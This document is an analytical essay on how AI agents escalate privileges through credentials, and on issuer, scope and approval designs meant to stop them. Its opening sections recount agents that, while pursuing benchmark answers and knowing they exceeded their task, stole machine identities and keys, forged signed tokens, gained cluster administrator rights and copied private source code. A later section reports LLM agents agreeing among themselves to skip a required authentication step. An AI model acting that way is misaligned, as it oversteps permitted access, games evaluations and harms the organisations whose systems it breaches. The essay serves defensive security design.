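Hugging Face runs its workers under Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The cluster has a control system that sets what each program and machine may do. It also has a store of secrets, the passwords and keys that programs need.

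trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), which follows Hugging Face's timeline step by step, describes how an agent escalated from inside a worker. It took the temporary credentials of the machine underneath and identified itself to the control system as that machine. It then requested tokens for another service, a storage driver. The control system issued them through its normal, documented procedure, and they were valid for 24 hours. The storage driver had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. The agent used that permission to start a program with full control of its host machine, and eventually spread to eleven machines.

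This part of the intrusion most resembles an agent that obtains credentials during a task. The agent had stolen the machine's identity and used it to request the storage driver's tokens, so it did not need to steal them. The issuer was working as designed when it signed the tokens, because the request came from a recognised machine and the rules permitted it.

Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, got the same kind of machine credential from a different worker and achieved much less. According to OpenAI, the credential let the agent read information about its own machine and the program running there, but the control system denied its attempts to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. The two workers may have had different settings. Still, anyone who tested the machine credential only by trying such actions would have seen its held permissions, which were narrow, and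 missed its reachable permissions, which included everything the storage driver could do.

The agents then began finding credentials in bulk. One entry in the secret store contained 136 keys, according to trackr.live. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories at 19:32 on 11 July and a key for Hugging Face's private network at 20:18. At 21:06 they confirmed that a token for its internal messaging platform worked.

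The most powerful credential the agent found that evening belonged to a connector, a service that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Several clusters accepted the same credential. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a configuration error had also placed the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights, and the agent gained the resulting access at 22:43. Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by trackr.live, shows that the agent held administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

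OpenAI's account of this step is somewhat different. It says an agent read the connector's credential shortly before midnight and used it to list about 54 destinations. It reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and, separately, a highly privileged program that agents started in another. Hugging Face's times are probably more accurate, because it could compare the agents' actions with its own platform's logs. The two companies may report different numbers of clusters because they define administrator access differently. In both accounts, a credential stored in one cluster gave access to others.

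### Tokens the agents signed themselves

The secret store also contained the private key that Hugging Face used to sign certain identity tokens. A token works only until it expires, but an agent with the signing key can sign new ones and choose the claims they contain. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agent "minted its own short-lived, correctly-signed identity tokens".

According to OpenAI's report, the agents confirmed at 09:50 on 12 July that a forged token worked on Hugging Face's internal storage service. An agent later used such a token to download a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym, another security test.

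Short lifetimes did little to restrain an agent that could forge tokens, because it could replace each token as it expired. Hugging Face's issuing system also had no record of the forged tokens, since it had not issued them. As trackr.live points out, a service can still reject a correctly signed token that names the wrong recipient or subject, or can check permission separately. The forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but other services relying on the same key might have rejected them.

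The agents had to combine two credentials to get some of the source code. They had found the repository key on the evening of 11 July, but Hugging Face also restricted access to its repositories at the network level. Late on 12 July, they used the stolen network key to enroll the computer at Modal in Hugging Face's private network. By 00:50 the next morning they had downloaded source code, and OpenAI counts four private repositories in total. Under the growth rule, the two keys were prerequisites for this access, and the agents had collected them less than an hour apart.

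The agents could also write to some repositories. They modified one, opened a draft proposal to merge a change, and triggered the automated process that tests new code. The change never reached a released product. trackr.live credits this to a policy of checking what the build process was allowed to run, instead of trusting a proposal because it came from a known integration.

According to noze, the last recorded action at Hugging Face came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

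Six days after the intrusion ended, agents used a stolen key in a further escalation inside OpenAI. On 13 July, agents had exploited another flaw in OpenAI's package service to steal its signing key. On 19 July, agents that had taken no part in the theft, running on a different internal model, found a stored copy of the key and code for forging tokens. They used these to sign a new administrator token. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's secret store and gained administrator rights over a cluster. OpenAI stresses that this escalation was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Its responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

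### How many agents took part, and how fast they moved

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The whole campaign lasted four and a half days, including preparation outside Hugging Face. The agents spent roughly two and a half days in the company's own systems.

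noze gives the daily totals. The agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, which alone accounts for 44% of the total. On the busiest day they averaged more than five actions a minute. The count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it says little about how many of them succeeded.

Hugging Face first described the attacker as a single autonomous system working through a swarm of short-lived environments. Wijk and colleagues, who had data from the agents' side, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the data missed a small part of the activity, and there was so much of it that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

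The message board let the agents share credentials. One GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from it and read ten protected rows of a dataset, without having broken into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, so an auditor relying on that design would have had no reason to consider their combined permissions.

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers to cheat with. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either reading, pursuing a task led the agents to attack. They also recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had set them to do.

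The impossible tasks seem to have contributed a good deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that can complete its task has less reason to look for permissions its principal never meant it to have.

The hypothetical purchasing agent described earlier took eight seconds to go from a proof of membership to approving large payments. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the real agents took about six and a half hours to go from their first command on a worker to administrator rights. They probably took longer because they had to find most of their credentials, while the purchasing agent only had to request them. Once they had the connector's credential, they gained access to two clusters in a second.

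Nobody intervened during the six and a half hours, which fell on Saturday, 11 July. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signals but did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### What the flaws contributed and what the credentials contributed

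Several commentators see the incident mainly as a credential failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of what the agents achieved after they could run code to exposed service credentials. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes the escalation as a short series of credential reads, none of which required the agents to defeat an authentication check. Delinea sells software for controlling privileged accounts, so this reading suits its business, but the sequence of events at Hugging Face largely supports it.

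| Step | Software flaws | Valid credentials and permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Administering OpenAI's package service, 26 June | Caused the service to sign a token it should have refused | A shared credential gave access to the service, and the new token allowed agents to create accounts |
| Reaching the internet, 8 July | Opened the route | No decisive role reported |
| Entering Hugging Face's workers, 11 July | Disclosed internal settings and later let agents run commands | User accounts let agents publish datasets |
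| Controlling machines in a cluster, 11 July | None reported | The control system issued tokens for a storage driver with very wide permissions |
| Administering clusters, 11 July | None reported | Several clusters accepted one connector credential, which had administrator rights by mistake |
| Reading private files, 12 July | None reported | Agents signed tokens with a stolen key |
| Copying source code, 13 July | None reported | Agents combined a network key with a repository key |

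The flaws mattered most at the boundaries between OpenAI's test environment, the internet and Hugging Face's production systems. Without the flaws in the dataset software, the 14 user tokens would have let the agents act only as those 14 users, and the published accounts don't indicate another way into production. Once inside, the agents hardly needed new flaws. Fixing the dataset software would have prevented this intrusion, but any later intruder who got into a worker would still have found the same connector credential and signing key.

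If Hugging Face had fixed its permissions but not the flaws, the agents could still have run code on the workers and read whatever the workers could read. But they could not have used a storage driver to start programs across a cluster, or a connector to administer several clusters. This is partly guesswork, because such persistent agents might have found other routes. Still, it suggests that the agents got in through the flaws and got as far as they did mostly because of the credentials.

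"Valid" meant different things for different credentials. The storage driver's tokens were fully valid because a legitimate issuer had granted them under its rules. The connector's credential was valid too, but it had administrator rights by mistake. The June administrator token had a genuine signature only because a flaw led the service to sign it in error, and the tokens signed with the stolen key came from no legitimate issuer. A service that checked only the signature would have accepted any of these credentials.

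The agents did less harm than their permissions allowed. The customer content they reached was five datasets with material from security tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages. According to noze, they read an internal database but did not write to it. They also took source code and many credentials, which is serious, but with administrator rights they could have destroyed or altered much more. Their goals seem to have limited the damage at least as much as any remaining control did.

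This one case does not show how often ordinary agents behave this way. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, given them unusually long to work and removed safeguards that customers' agents have. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. But OpenAI was measuring its own product, and a behaviour that was common could still occur often across millions of tasks after a hundredfold reduction.

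According to an editor's note in Delinea's article, Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to production systems at three organisations during misconfigured security tests. This makes it harder to blame the events at Hugging Face on one unusual model from OpenAI, though Anthropic's tests were also about computer security.

### Which lessons apply to verifiable credentials

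The agents collected access tokens, API keys, private keys and accounts. None were W3C verifiable credentials (VCs), so the intrusion's lessons apply to VCs only where VCs work the same way.

Verifiable credentials (VCs) also depend on signing keys, so anyone who copies an issuer's private key can sign false claims in the issuer's name. The harm could spread further than at Hugging Face, because organisations the issuer has never dealt with may accept the forgeries, and the issuer might not notice for some time.

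The connector's credential was dangerous because of how the clusters treated the account behind it. Similarly, a modest verifiable credential could be just as dangerous if a verifier's policy were too generous.

The 14 exposed user tokens are a poorer guide to the risk from key-bound verifiable credentials (VCs), because an agent that found such VCs in a public dataset could not have used them. Key binding would have helped much less inside Hugging Face's workers, where the agents could run commands and might have used any signing key available to the worker.

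The incident also provides little evidence about a kind of escalation that VCs for agents might allow, in which an issuer accepts one credential as grounds for signing a more powerful one. The closest example is the control system that issued tokens for the storage driver, but it applied a fixed rule within a single company. The agents found most of their other credentials in storage or in public. No independent issuer reviewed the credentials they already held to decide whether to issue more.

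## Who should decide whether an agent gets a more powerful credential?

An agent that escalates through issuers has to request each credential, so an issuer can refuse. A refusal also blocks every later credential that depends on that one. Refusing is much easier than having to notice the credential later, revoke it and undo whatever the agent did with it. Issuers don't get this chance when an agent finds a credential in storage, as the agents did for most of the credentials they got at Hugging Face.

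The evidence so far favours using written rules for most of these decisions and having a person decide on the few credentials that would give an agent much more access. A language model is useful as an extra reviewer, provided it can refuse requests but not grant them.

### What an issuer can check

| What the issuer checks | How it can check | What a good result proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
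| The requester's key | The agent signs a one-time value | The requester controls the registered key | Whose instructions the agent is following |
| The principal | The principal signs a statement about the agent | The principal accepts the agent as its own | Whether the principal wants it to have this credential |
| The purpose | The agent explains its request, or the issuer looks up the task in the principal's records | An explanation proves nothing, while a record shows that the principal ordered the task | Whether the agent will use the credential only for that task |
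| The software | The machine running the agent reports which program it loaded, or the issuer sends test questions | The expected program is running, or something gives the expected answers | What the agent has read since it started |
| Existing credentials | The agent presents them | The agent has these credentials | Which others it has |

The agent's own explanation of why it needs the credential is weak evidence because a compromised agent will write whatever is most likely to get the request approved. An order number is better because the issuer can look it up in a purchasing system that the agent cannot edit.

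Checking the software is difficult. The OpenID Foundation's working group distinguishes five identities that security reviewers often confuse: the agent's code, the particular running copy, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential and the subject the agent acts for. Two agents can run the same model under different instructions and behave very differently, and the group says existing identity frameworks cannot represent this difference.

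The check on existing credentials addresses escalation most directly, but an agent can get around it. Suppose an issuer refuses to let any agent that can register suppliers also approve payments. An agent that can already register suppliers can leave that credential out of its presentation. Because holders of verifiable credentials (VCs) choose what to disclose, a wallet can't prove that an agent lacks a particular credential. The issuer can keep a record of what it has signed for each agent, but that record won't include other issuers' credentials unless the issuers share their records, which would reduce the holders' privacy.

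### A worked design: AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes unusually thorough checks. The agent's controller (the party that sets it up) creates a decentralized identifier (DID) with two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID's public record, while the operational key only signs everyday requests. If the controller keeps the administrative key away from the agent, someone who takes over the agent can request credentials in its name but cannot replace its keys.

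To get a credential, the agent sends the issuer a signed list of claims about itself, and the issuer checks each one. The issuer confirms that the agent's controller is genuine by consulting a trusted registry, or by finding the controller's decentralized identifier (DID) on a website whose ownership the issuer can verify. It then asks the controller to sign a statement that the agent belongs to it.

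To check an agent's claim about which language model it uses, the issuer looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text a model generates. Only someone with secret information can produce the pattern, but anyone can detect it with public information. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and accepts the claim if it detects the watermark in the reply.

The issuer sends test queries to check whether each tool is available and whether the agent calls it correctly. It also runs a standard benchmark and writes the score into the credential. The paper's sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of agents' abilities, and links to the full results. Claims about legal compliance go to an issuer with the right qualifications.

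These checks would catch many, but not all, impostors and false claims. An agent that runs on a cheaper model could forward the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use and return the watermarked answer, so passing the test shows only that the agent has access to the claimed model.

A genuine agent that an attacker has taken over would still pass a check of its controller, model, tools and benchmark score, because all of these stay the same. A high score can even be a reason for caution, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same credential.

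Xu and colleagues add tests for when two agents interact. One agent gives the other a small task that requires tools, and the two can compare fingerprints of their conversation to check that neither has lost track of it. A compromised agent that still works properly would also pass these tests.

Xu and colleagues' security proof assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly. In the prototype, the issuer is a small web service that inserts the applicant's DID into a ready-made template and signs it. They found that registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would cost about $0.88, and that authentication and the interaction tests together took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents at once. They did not measure how often an issuer using their checks would catch a false claim.

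### When language models ran the procedure

In the Berlin prototype, language models ran the whole procedure for exchanging new agents' basic credentials for richer ones. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues did this partly because a model can interpret claims written as free text. They also wanted the agents to be able to adapt the procedure, for example by authenticating only one side when circumstances allowed.

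They tested three processes. In two of them, a pair of agents from the same organisation authenticated each other, and then one issued a credential to the other. One organisation's agents used the software toolkit LangChain and the other's used AutoGen. Each of these two processes had 100 runs per model. In the third process, which had 10 runs per model, agents from the two organisations authenticated each other with credentials they already had. The paper reports five models but names only four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The total is 840 runs with four models or 1,050 with five.

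GPT-4.1 completed nearly all its runs with AutoGen and between organisations. Its completion rate was low with LangChain, even though the instructions were largely the same. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how the two toolkits gave agents their tools. They conclude that every model's completion rate needed improvement.

The runs failed for ordinary reasons. Some agents forgot data they had already received and asked for it again. Others authenticated and then waited forever instead of going on to the issuing step. Sometimes the two agents disagreed about which step they had reached. The models also damaged credentials while copying them, by dropping required fields or misspelling attribute names, so the signatures no longer matched. A few failures had nothing to do with the models, such as when the software could not find a definition that a credential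 referred to.

The models also made the procedure slow and expensive. Looking up DIDs and running the signature software took less than 1% of the total time, and the agents spent nearly all the rest waiting for a model to respond. Every credential passed through a model several times as text. When something went wrong, agents sometimes encouraged each other to try again without being instructed to.

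Most of these failures were safe, because an agent failed to get a credential that it should have received. In one run, however, an agent issued a credential that it should have withheld. The instructions required both agents to authenticate, but one failed to, and the two agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The paper doesn't identify which agent failed. If it was the requesting agent, the issuer signed a credential for a party whose identity it had not established. If it was the issuer, the requesting agent accepted a credential from an unverified source, which is a smaller problem for escalation.

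One such case in roughly 800 to 1,000 issuing runs is a low rate, though a single case gives only a rough estimate. At that rate, a company handling 10,000 requests a day would see about ten cases a day. The experiment included no attacker, and the agents in this run made an exception without anyone pushing them to. A compromised agent could argue for one repeatedly.

Two language models can agree to skip any step of a procedure they run by conversation, but not a step that ordinary code enforces. The signature software in the prototype rejected damaged credentials every time, whatever the agents concluded about them, and the dangerous error happened in the part of the procedure that the models controlled.

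The models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), are old by now, and newer ones probably copy credentials and keep track of steps much more reliably. It's less clear that newer models would follow a rule more consistently, because the far more capable agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against concluding that language models can never run security procedures, because the results depend heavily on their implementation. They still plan to use deterministic code, which always follows the same steps, to pass credentials between agents and tools. The model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret the claims it receives. This would prevent copying errors, but it would prevent agents from agreeing to skip a step only if the code also enforced the sequence.

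### Rules, language models and people

A policy engine is a program that compares each request with written rules and accepts or refuses it. It answers in a fraction of a second, always gives the same answer to the same request, and can't be persuaded to make an exception. People can also use its rules to calculate in advance which credentials an agent can reach. But it applies bad rules as well as good ones, as Hugging Face's control system did when it issued tokens for a storage driver with excessive permissions. It also can't judge a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

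A language model can sometimes fill that gap. For instance, it might flag that an agent assigned to summarise invoices has no reason to change a supplier's bank details. A person can notice this too, and may know that the supplier hasn't switched banks.

The best available comparison of automated and human review concerns commands rather than credentials. It comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites from earlier data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

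A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic says that most requests are probably routine. A better test is to include commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that when Anthropic ran such a test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier that labels commands as safe or dangerous caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

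The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed steady. This supports the objection that people approve by habit. But the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so asking less often would not be enough. People also need a question they can answer, and many users can't tell whether a line of code is dangerous.

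Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with automated review. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the change took effect for most paying users on 14 August. Anthropic also reports that business customers using automated review produce about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer automated review. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

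An 11% failure rate is nevertheless too high for a reviewer with the final say over powerful credentials, because a compromised agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 30% in three attempts and 69% in ten (1 − 0.89¹⁰). These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier tends to give similar answers to similar requests. Limiting the number of attempts still helps. Claude Code returns to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

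The safest way to combine these reviewers is to let the policy engine limit what access an agent can get, much as Parkinson and colleagues do. A language model then examines the requests that the rules allow, and it can refuse them or pass them to a person. Even if an attacker fools the model, the agent can't get more access than the rules permit.

### Asking a person only about the credentials that matter

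The OpenID group recommends that people set policies in advance instead of approving each action, which it argues becomes unworkable when an agent performs hundreds or thousands of actions in a session. These policies would cover which kinds of action an agent may take, which resources it may use and when it must stop and ask.

Suppose a company has 200 purchasing agents, and each needs a buying credential and an invoice credential every day. A manager who had to approve every credential would get 400 requests a day and would soon stop reading them. Each agent also needs to change a supplier's bank details about once a quarter. If the manager reviewed only those requests, about three would arrive per working day, which leaves enough time to phone the supplier.

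When a company decides which credentials need approval, it should consider both what each one permits directly and what further access it lets the agent obtain. In the earlier example, refusing the agent a seemingly clerical permission to edit bank details also kept it from approving large payments. To find such credentials, the company can remove each credential from its rules in turn and recalculate what the agent can reach. With 10,000 credentials and 50,000 rules, this takes about 2.6 billion steps, which a laptop can manage.

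An agent can work on other parts of its task while it waits for approval. The OpenID group suggests using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends a request to an identity server, which asks the person to approve or reject it on a separate device, usually a phone. If the person approves, the server issues the token.

With a separate approval channel, a compromised agent can't approve its own request. It could still mislead the person approving it if it wrote the description of the request, so the server should generate the description from the credential it is about to issue. For example, a finance manager can decide whether to approve a request that reads "Let this agent change the bank details of all suppliers."

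Asking for approval within the agent's own conversation is riskier. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, discusses a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that lets agents ask users for more information during a task. An agent could use it to request a user's password and then act as that user. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

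The post also compares approval fatigue with an older attack on logins, in which an attacker who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to that person's phone until they approve one to make the requests stop. A compromised agent could wear down an approver in the same way. An issuer can prevent this by blocking further requests for a credential once a person has refused it, and by alerting the security team if the agent keeps trying.

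NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as another way to reduce the number of requests. The person reviews what the agent intends to do before it starts, and the agent asks again only if it has to depart from the plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, and infers that people read plans carefully while clicking through individual requests. That is plausible, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show how well they spot dangerous ones.

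Human approval also requires someone to be available. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator rights on a Saturday, when nobody was responding to the warning signs. If an approval request goes unanswered, the issuer has to treat it as refused. This will sometimes delay legitimate work, and the company will be tempted to relax the rule.

### Who vouches for the issuers

A verifier's strict rules do little good if it accepts credentials from a careless issuer. Issuers face the same problem when they accept other issuers' credentials as evidence. In AgentDID, every verifier keeps its own list of trusted issuers and rejects credentials from anyone else. This is simple and gives each verifier full control, but thousands of organisations would each have to investigate the same issuers.

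Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest the European Union's eIDAS regulation as a possible model. It provides a legal framework for identifying and monitoring trusted issuers and for sharing lists of them. National authorities supervise companies that provide services such as electronic signatures, and each member state publishes a list of those that qualify, so a verifier in Portugal can rely on an Estonian provider without investigating it. The regulation covers people and organisations, so the EU would have to adapt it for agents that act on their behalf.

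A list like this would make it harder for an attacker to set up a fake issuer. It would not stop an attacker from forging credentials with a key stolen from a listed issuer, or show whether the rules of several honest issuers are safe when combined.

The OpenID group therefore wants to limit what each issuer may grant. Services use signed descriptions to evaluate unfamiliar issuers, and these would list the services and scopes for which each issuer can issue credentials. A travel agency's issuer could then certify booking agents, but a bank would automatically reject a payment credential from it. If a verifier could not confirm the issuer's status, it would have to refuse the credential instead of falling back on old keys or manual settings.

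The group suggests OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's own standards, as a way to do this, but concedes that it would not stop prompt injection. As evidence that such systems can work on a large scale, the group cites cable modems, hundreds of millions of which use certificates from manufacturers and network operators. The comparison holds for distributing and replacing keys. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because a modem with approved software does what that software specifies, whereas an approved agent may act differently after reading a web page.

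### Recommendations without legal force

The OpenID group's recommendations are non-binding advice to NIST. Besides policies set in advance and limits on issuers, the group recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of using a person's. It also recommends that issuers record who received each credential, on whose behalf and with what scope, so that investigators can trace who authorised what.

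More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government institutes, reached a scientific consensus in Singapore in 2026. They recommended that an agent have only the permissions its current task requires, and that any increase need explicit authorisation. They would reserve human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. The consensus has no legal force, and its contributors describe the practices they collected as exploratory.

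NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper is a draft for public comment and sets no requirements. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the draft's questions include basic ones, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation.

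In its August blog post, NIST recommends narrow, short-lived credentials, warns against relying too heavily on human approval, and says more guidance will follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses. It announces a conference session on 10 November 2026 at which NIST is due to discuss its next steps.

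## How much harm can narrow scope prevent?

A credential's scope determines how much harm a compromised agent can do with it. A narrow scope can limit a stolen token to one €45 payment, and it can make the token work at only one service. It does much less against an agent that uses many narrow permissions in turn, because each request may be within its limits while the total, or the combination, is something the principal would never have allowed.

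### What a scope can specify

A scope can limit the action (buying but not selling), the resource (one folder), the service that will accept the credential, the amount and the purpose. Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "read" or "payments", and each service defines what its labels mean. They describe actions reasonably well and resources roughly, but they have no standard way to specify an amount or a payee.

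Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *RFC 9396*, specify an extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program describe in detail what it wants to do. As Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, an ordinary scope is enough for a request to read somebody's profile, but not for a request to transfer €45 to one particular merchant. A program that wanted to make that transfer would have to ask for something like this:

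```
scope=payments
```

With the extension, a program can ask for a single transfer. This example comes from a Japanese-language guide to *RFC 9396*:

```
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"amount": "100.00", "currency": "EUR"},
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}
}]
```

A "payments" scope could cover any payment to anyone. A structured request can instead specify the type of transaction, the amount and the payee's account. According to Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 — Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)*, the issuer puts the details it grants into the access token, and the payment service enforces them. A compromised agent with such a token can't increase the amount or send the money elsewhere, but it may be able to make the same payment twice if the payment service doesn't keep a record of the first one.

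Structured requests are awkward for an agent that has just discovered a service, because the agent has to know which details the service expects. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RFC 9396 gives software no standard way to look these details up, so the parties must agree on them beforehand. The draft proposes a way to look them up and an error message for requests that contain too little detail. For now, RFC 9396 is easiest to use between partners who already know each other, where agents least need to obtain credentials at run time.

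Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce. A bank can check that a payment matches the approved amount and account, but it can't tell whether the money is for printer paper. A company can partly solve this by replacing the purpose with something a service can check, such as the number of an open order.

These examples concern OAuth access tokens. A verifiable credential (VC) can contain similar limits in its claims, as in Deville's proposed credential for cancelling one rental booking. These limits work only if the verifier understands and enforces them.

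### Tokens for one service only

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses audiences to stop an attacker from reusing a token at another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, version of 28 July) requires an agent's software to include the target MCP server's address when it requests a token. The issuer can then write that address into the token, and the server must refuse any token issued for a different service.

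Suppose the purchasing agent connects to a supplier's server that an attacker has broken into. The attacker copies the agent's token and tries it on the company's accounting system, which trusts the same issuer. The token may work if the accounting system checks only the signature. Checking the audience as well would make the system reject the token, because the audience is the supplier's address.

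Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding an agent's token to another service; the server must get its own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding the token could cause the other service's logs to attribute the request to the wrong party and could let the agent bypass controls such as limits on the number of requests.

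Audience restriction works only if the issuer supports it, and a thief can still use a copied bearer token at the service it was issued for. It also doesn't help if the agent can request a new token for another service.

At Hugging Face, several clusters accepted the same connector credential. If each cluster had accepted only its own credential, the agents would have had to steal a separate one for each. They might still have done so, because they were already reading stored secrets in bulk.

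### Limits on the total

The purchasing agent's buying credential limits each purchase to €500, but a compromised agent can still spend €100,000 by making 200 purchases. If the company adds a daily limit of €2,000, the agent can make only four €500 purchases a day. It would then need 50 days to spend €100,000, and somebody in the accounts department would probably notice before then.

A supplier can check the €500 limit by comparing the credential with the order, but not the daily total, which depends on purchases the agent made after the issuer signed the credential. This is a problem for offline verification, one of the main attractions of VCs. If 50 suppliers each kept their own count and allowed €2,000 a day, the agent could spend €100,000 a day.

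The suppliers therefore need a shared record to check before accepting each order. The record must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. If an agent that has spent €1,500 places €500 orders with two suppliers at once, both may read the balance before either order is recorded. Both will then accept, and the agent will have spent €2,500. If the limit applies to the whole company, the record must include spending by all the company's agents. When the record is unavailable, suppliers have to refuse orders or risk letting spending exceed the limit.

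A shared record requires a central service, which offline verification was supposed to avoid. The company's bank is well placed to keep the record, since the money already passes through it.

A company can also keep the count at the issuer. The issuer could sign at most four credentials a day, each for one purchase of up to €500 from one named supplier. The supplier could check each credential offline and would only have to record which ones it had already accepted. This is less flexible, because an agent that obtains a €500 credential for a €30 purchase has used up a quarter of its daily allowance. The agent could avoid this waste by requesting a credential for the exact sum, provided the issuer limits the total amount of money instead of the number of credentials.

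Limits on totals also work for things other than money, such as the number of invoices an agent reads or messages it sends. They help little when a single action does the damage. For example, an attacker can redirect a large payment by changing one supplier's bank details.

### What MCP leaves to each server

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described six authorisation gaps in MCP. The July specification narrows some of them but leaves much to the people who build and run the servers.

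| Gap described in April 2026 | Position under the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| One login gives an agent every tool on a server | Servers can require more scope for particular operations, but they don't have to |
| A tool can be tricked into using the server's wider permissions | Consent rules cover one form of this attack |
| One server concentrates the permissions of all its tools | Still possible |
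| Each tool keeps a separate log | No common record |
| Agents can see tools they should not know about | Tool lists no longer vary by connection, which doesn't make them shorter |
| Nothing links a tool call to the consent behind it | A token can show the scopes granted, but not whether the user wanted this call |

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), a February announcement, describes how servers could already demand extra scopes, so the claim about access to every tool was too strong as a description of the protocol. Suppose an agent has a token for reading files and calls a tool that writes one. The server can refuse and reply that the operation needs the scope "files:write". The agent's software then asks the issuer for a new token and tries again. A server can also base the required scope on the details of the call, so changing a public file can need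 less permission than changing a confidential one.

But the MCP specification makes authorisation optional. Servers that communicate with the agent as local programs are not supposed to use this procedure, and take their credentials from their environment instead. The working group also found no guidance on how to define scopes for tools, so developers had to invent their own. GitHub built a separate layer in front of the standard software, which meant processing each request twice. It also found that some scopes don't correspond to a single tool, because the permission a tool needs can depend on what the agent uses it for. So if a server's developers haven't done this work, a login may still give access to every tool on the server.

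Permissions also accumulate when an agent's software follows the specification. When it asks for a broader token, it is supposed to request the new scopes along with all those it requested before. An agent that starts by reading files, then needs to write one and later delete one, ends up with a single token for all three. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it needs for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation says the rule supports long tasks that require more privileges as new information appears. But the rule is unhelpful for containment, because the agent can still write files after it no longer needs to. A cautious developer could keep a separate token for each operation, and an issuer can always refuse the larger request.

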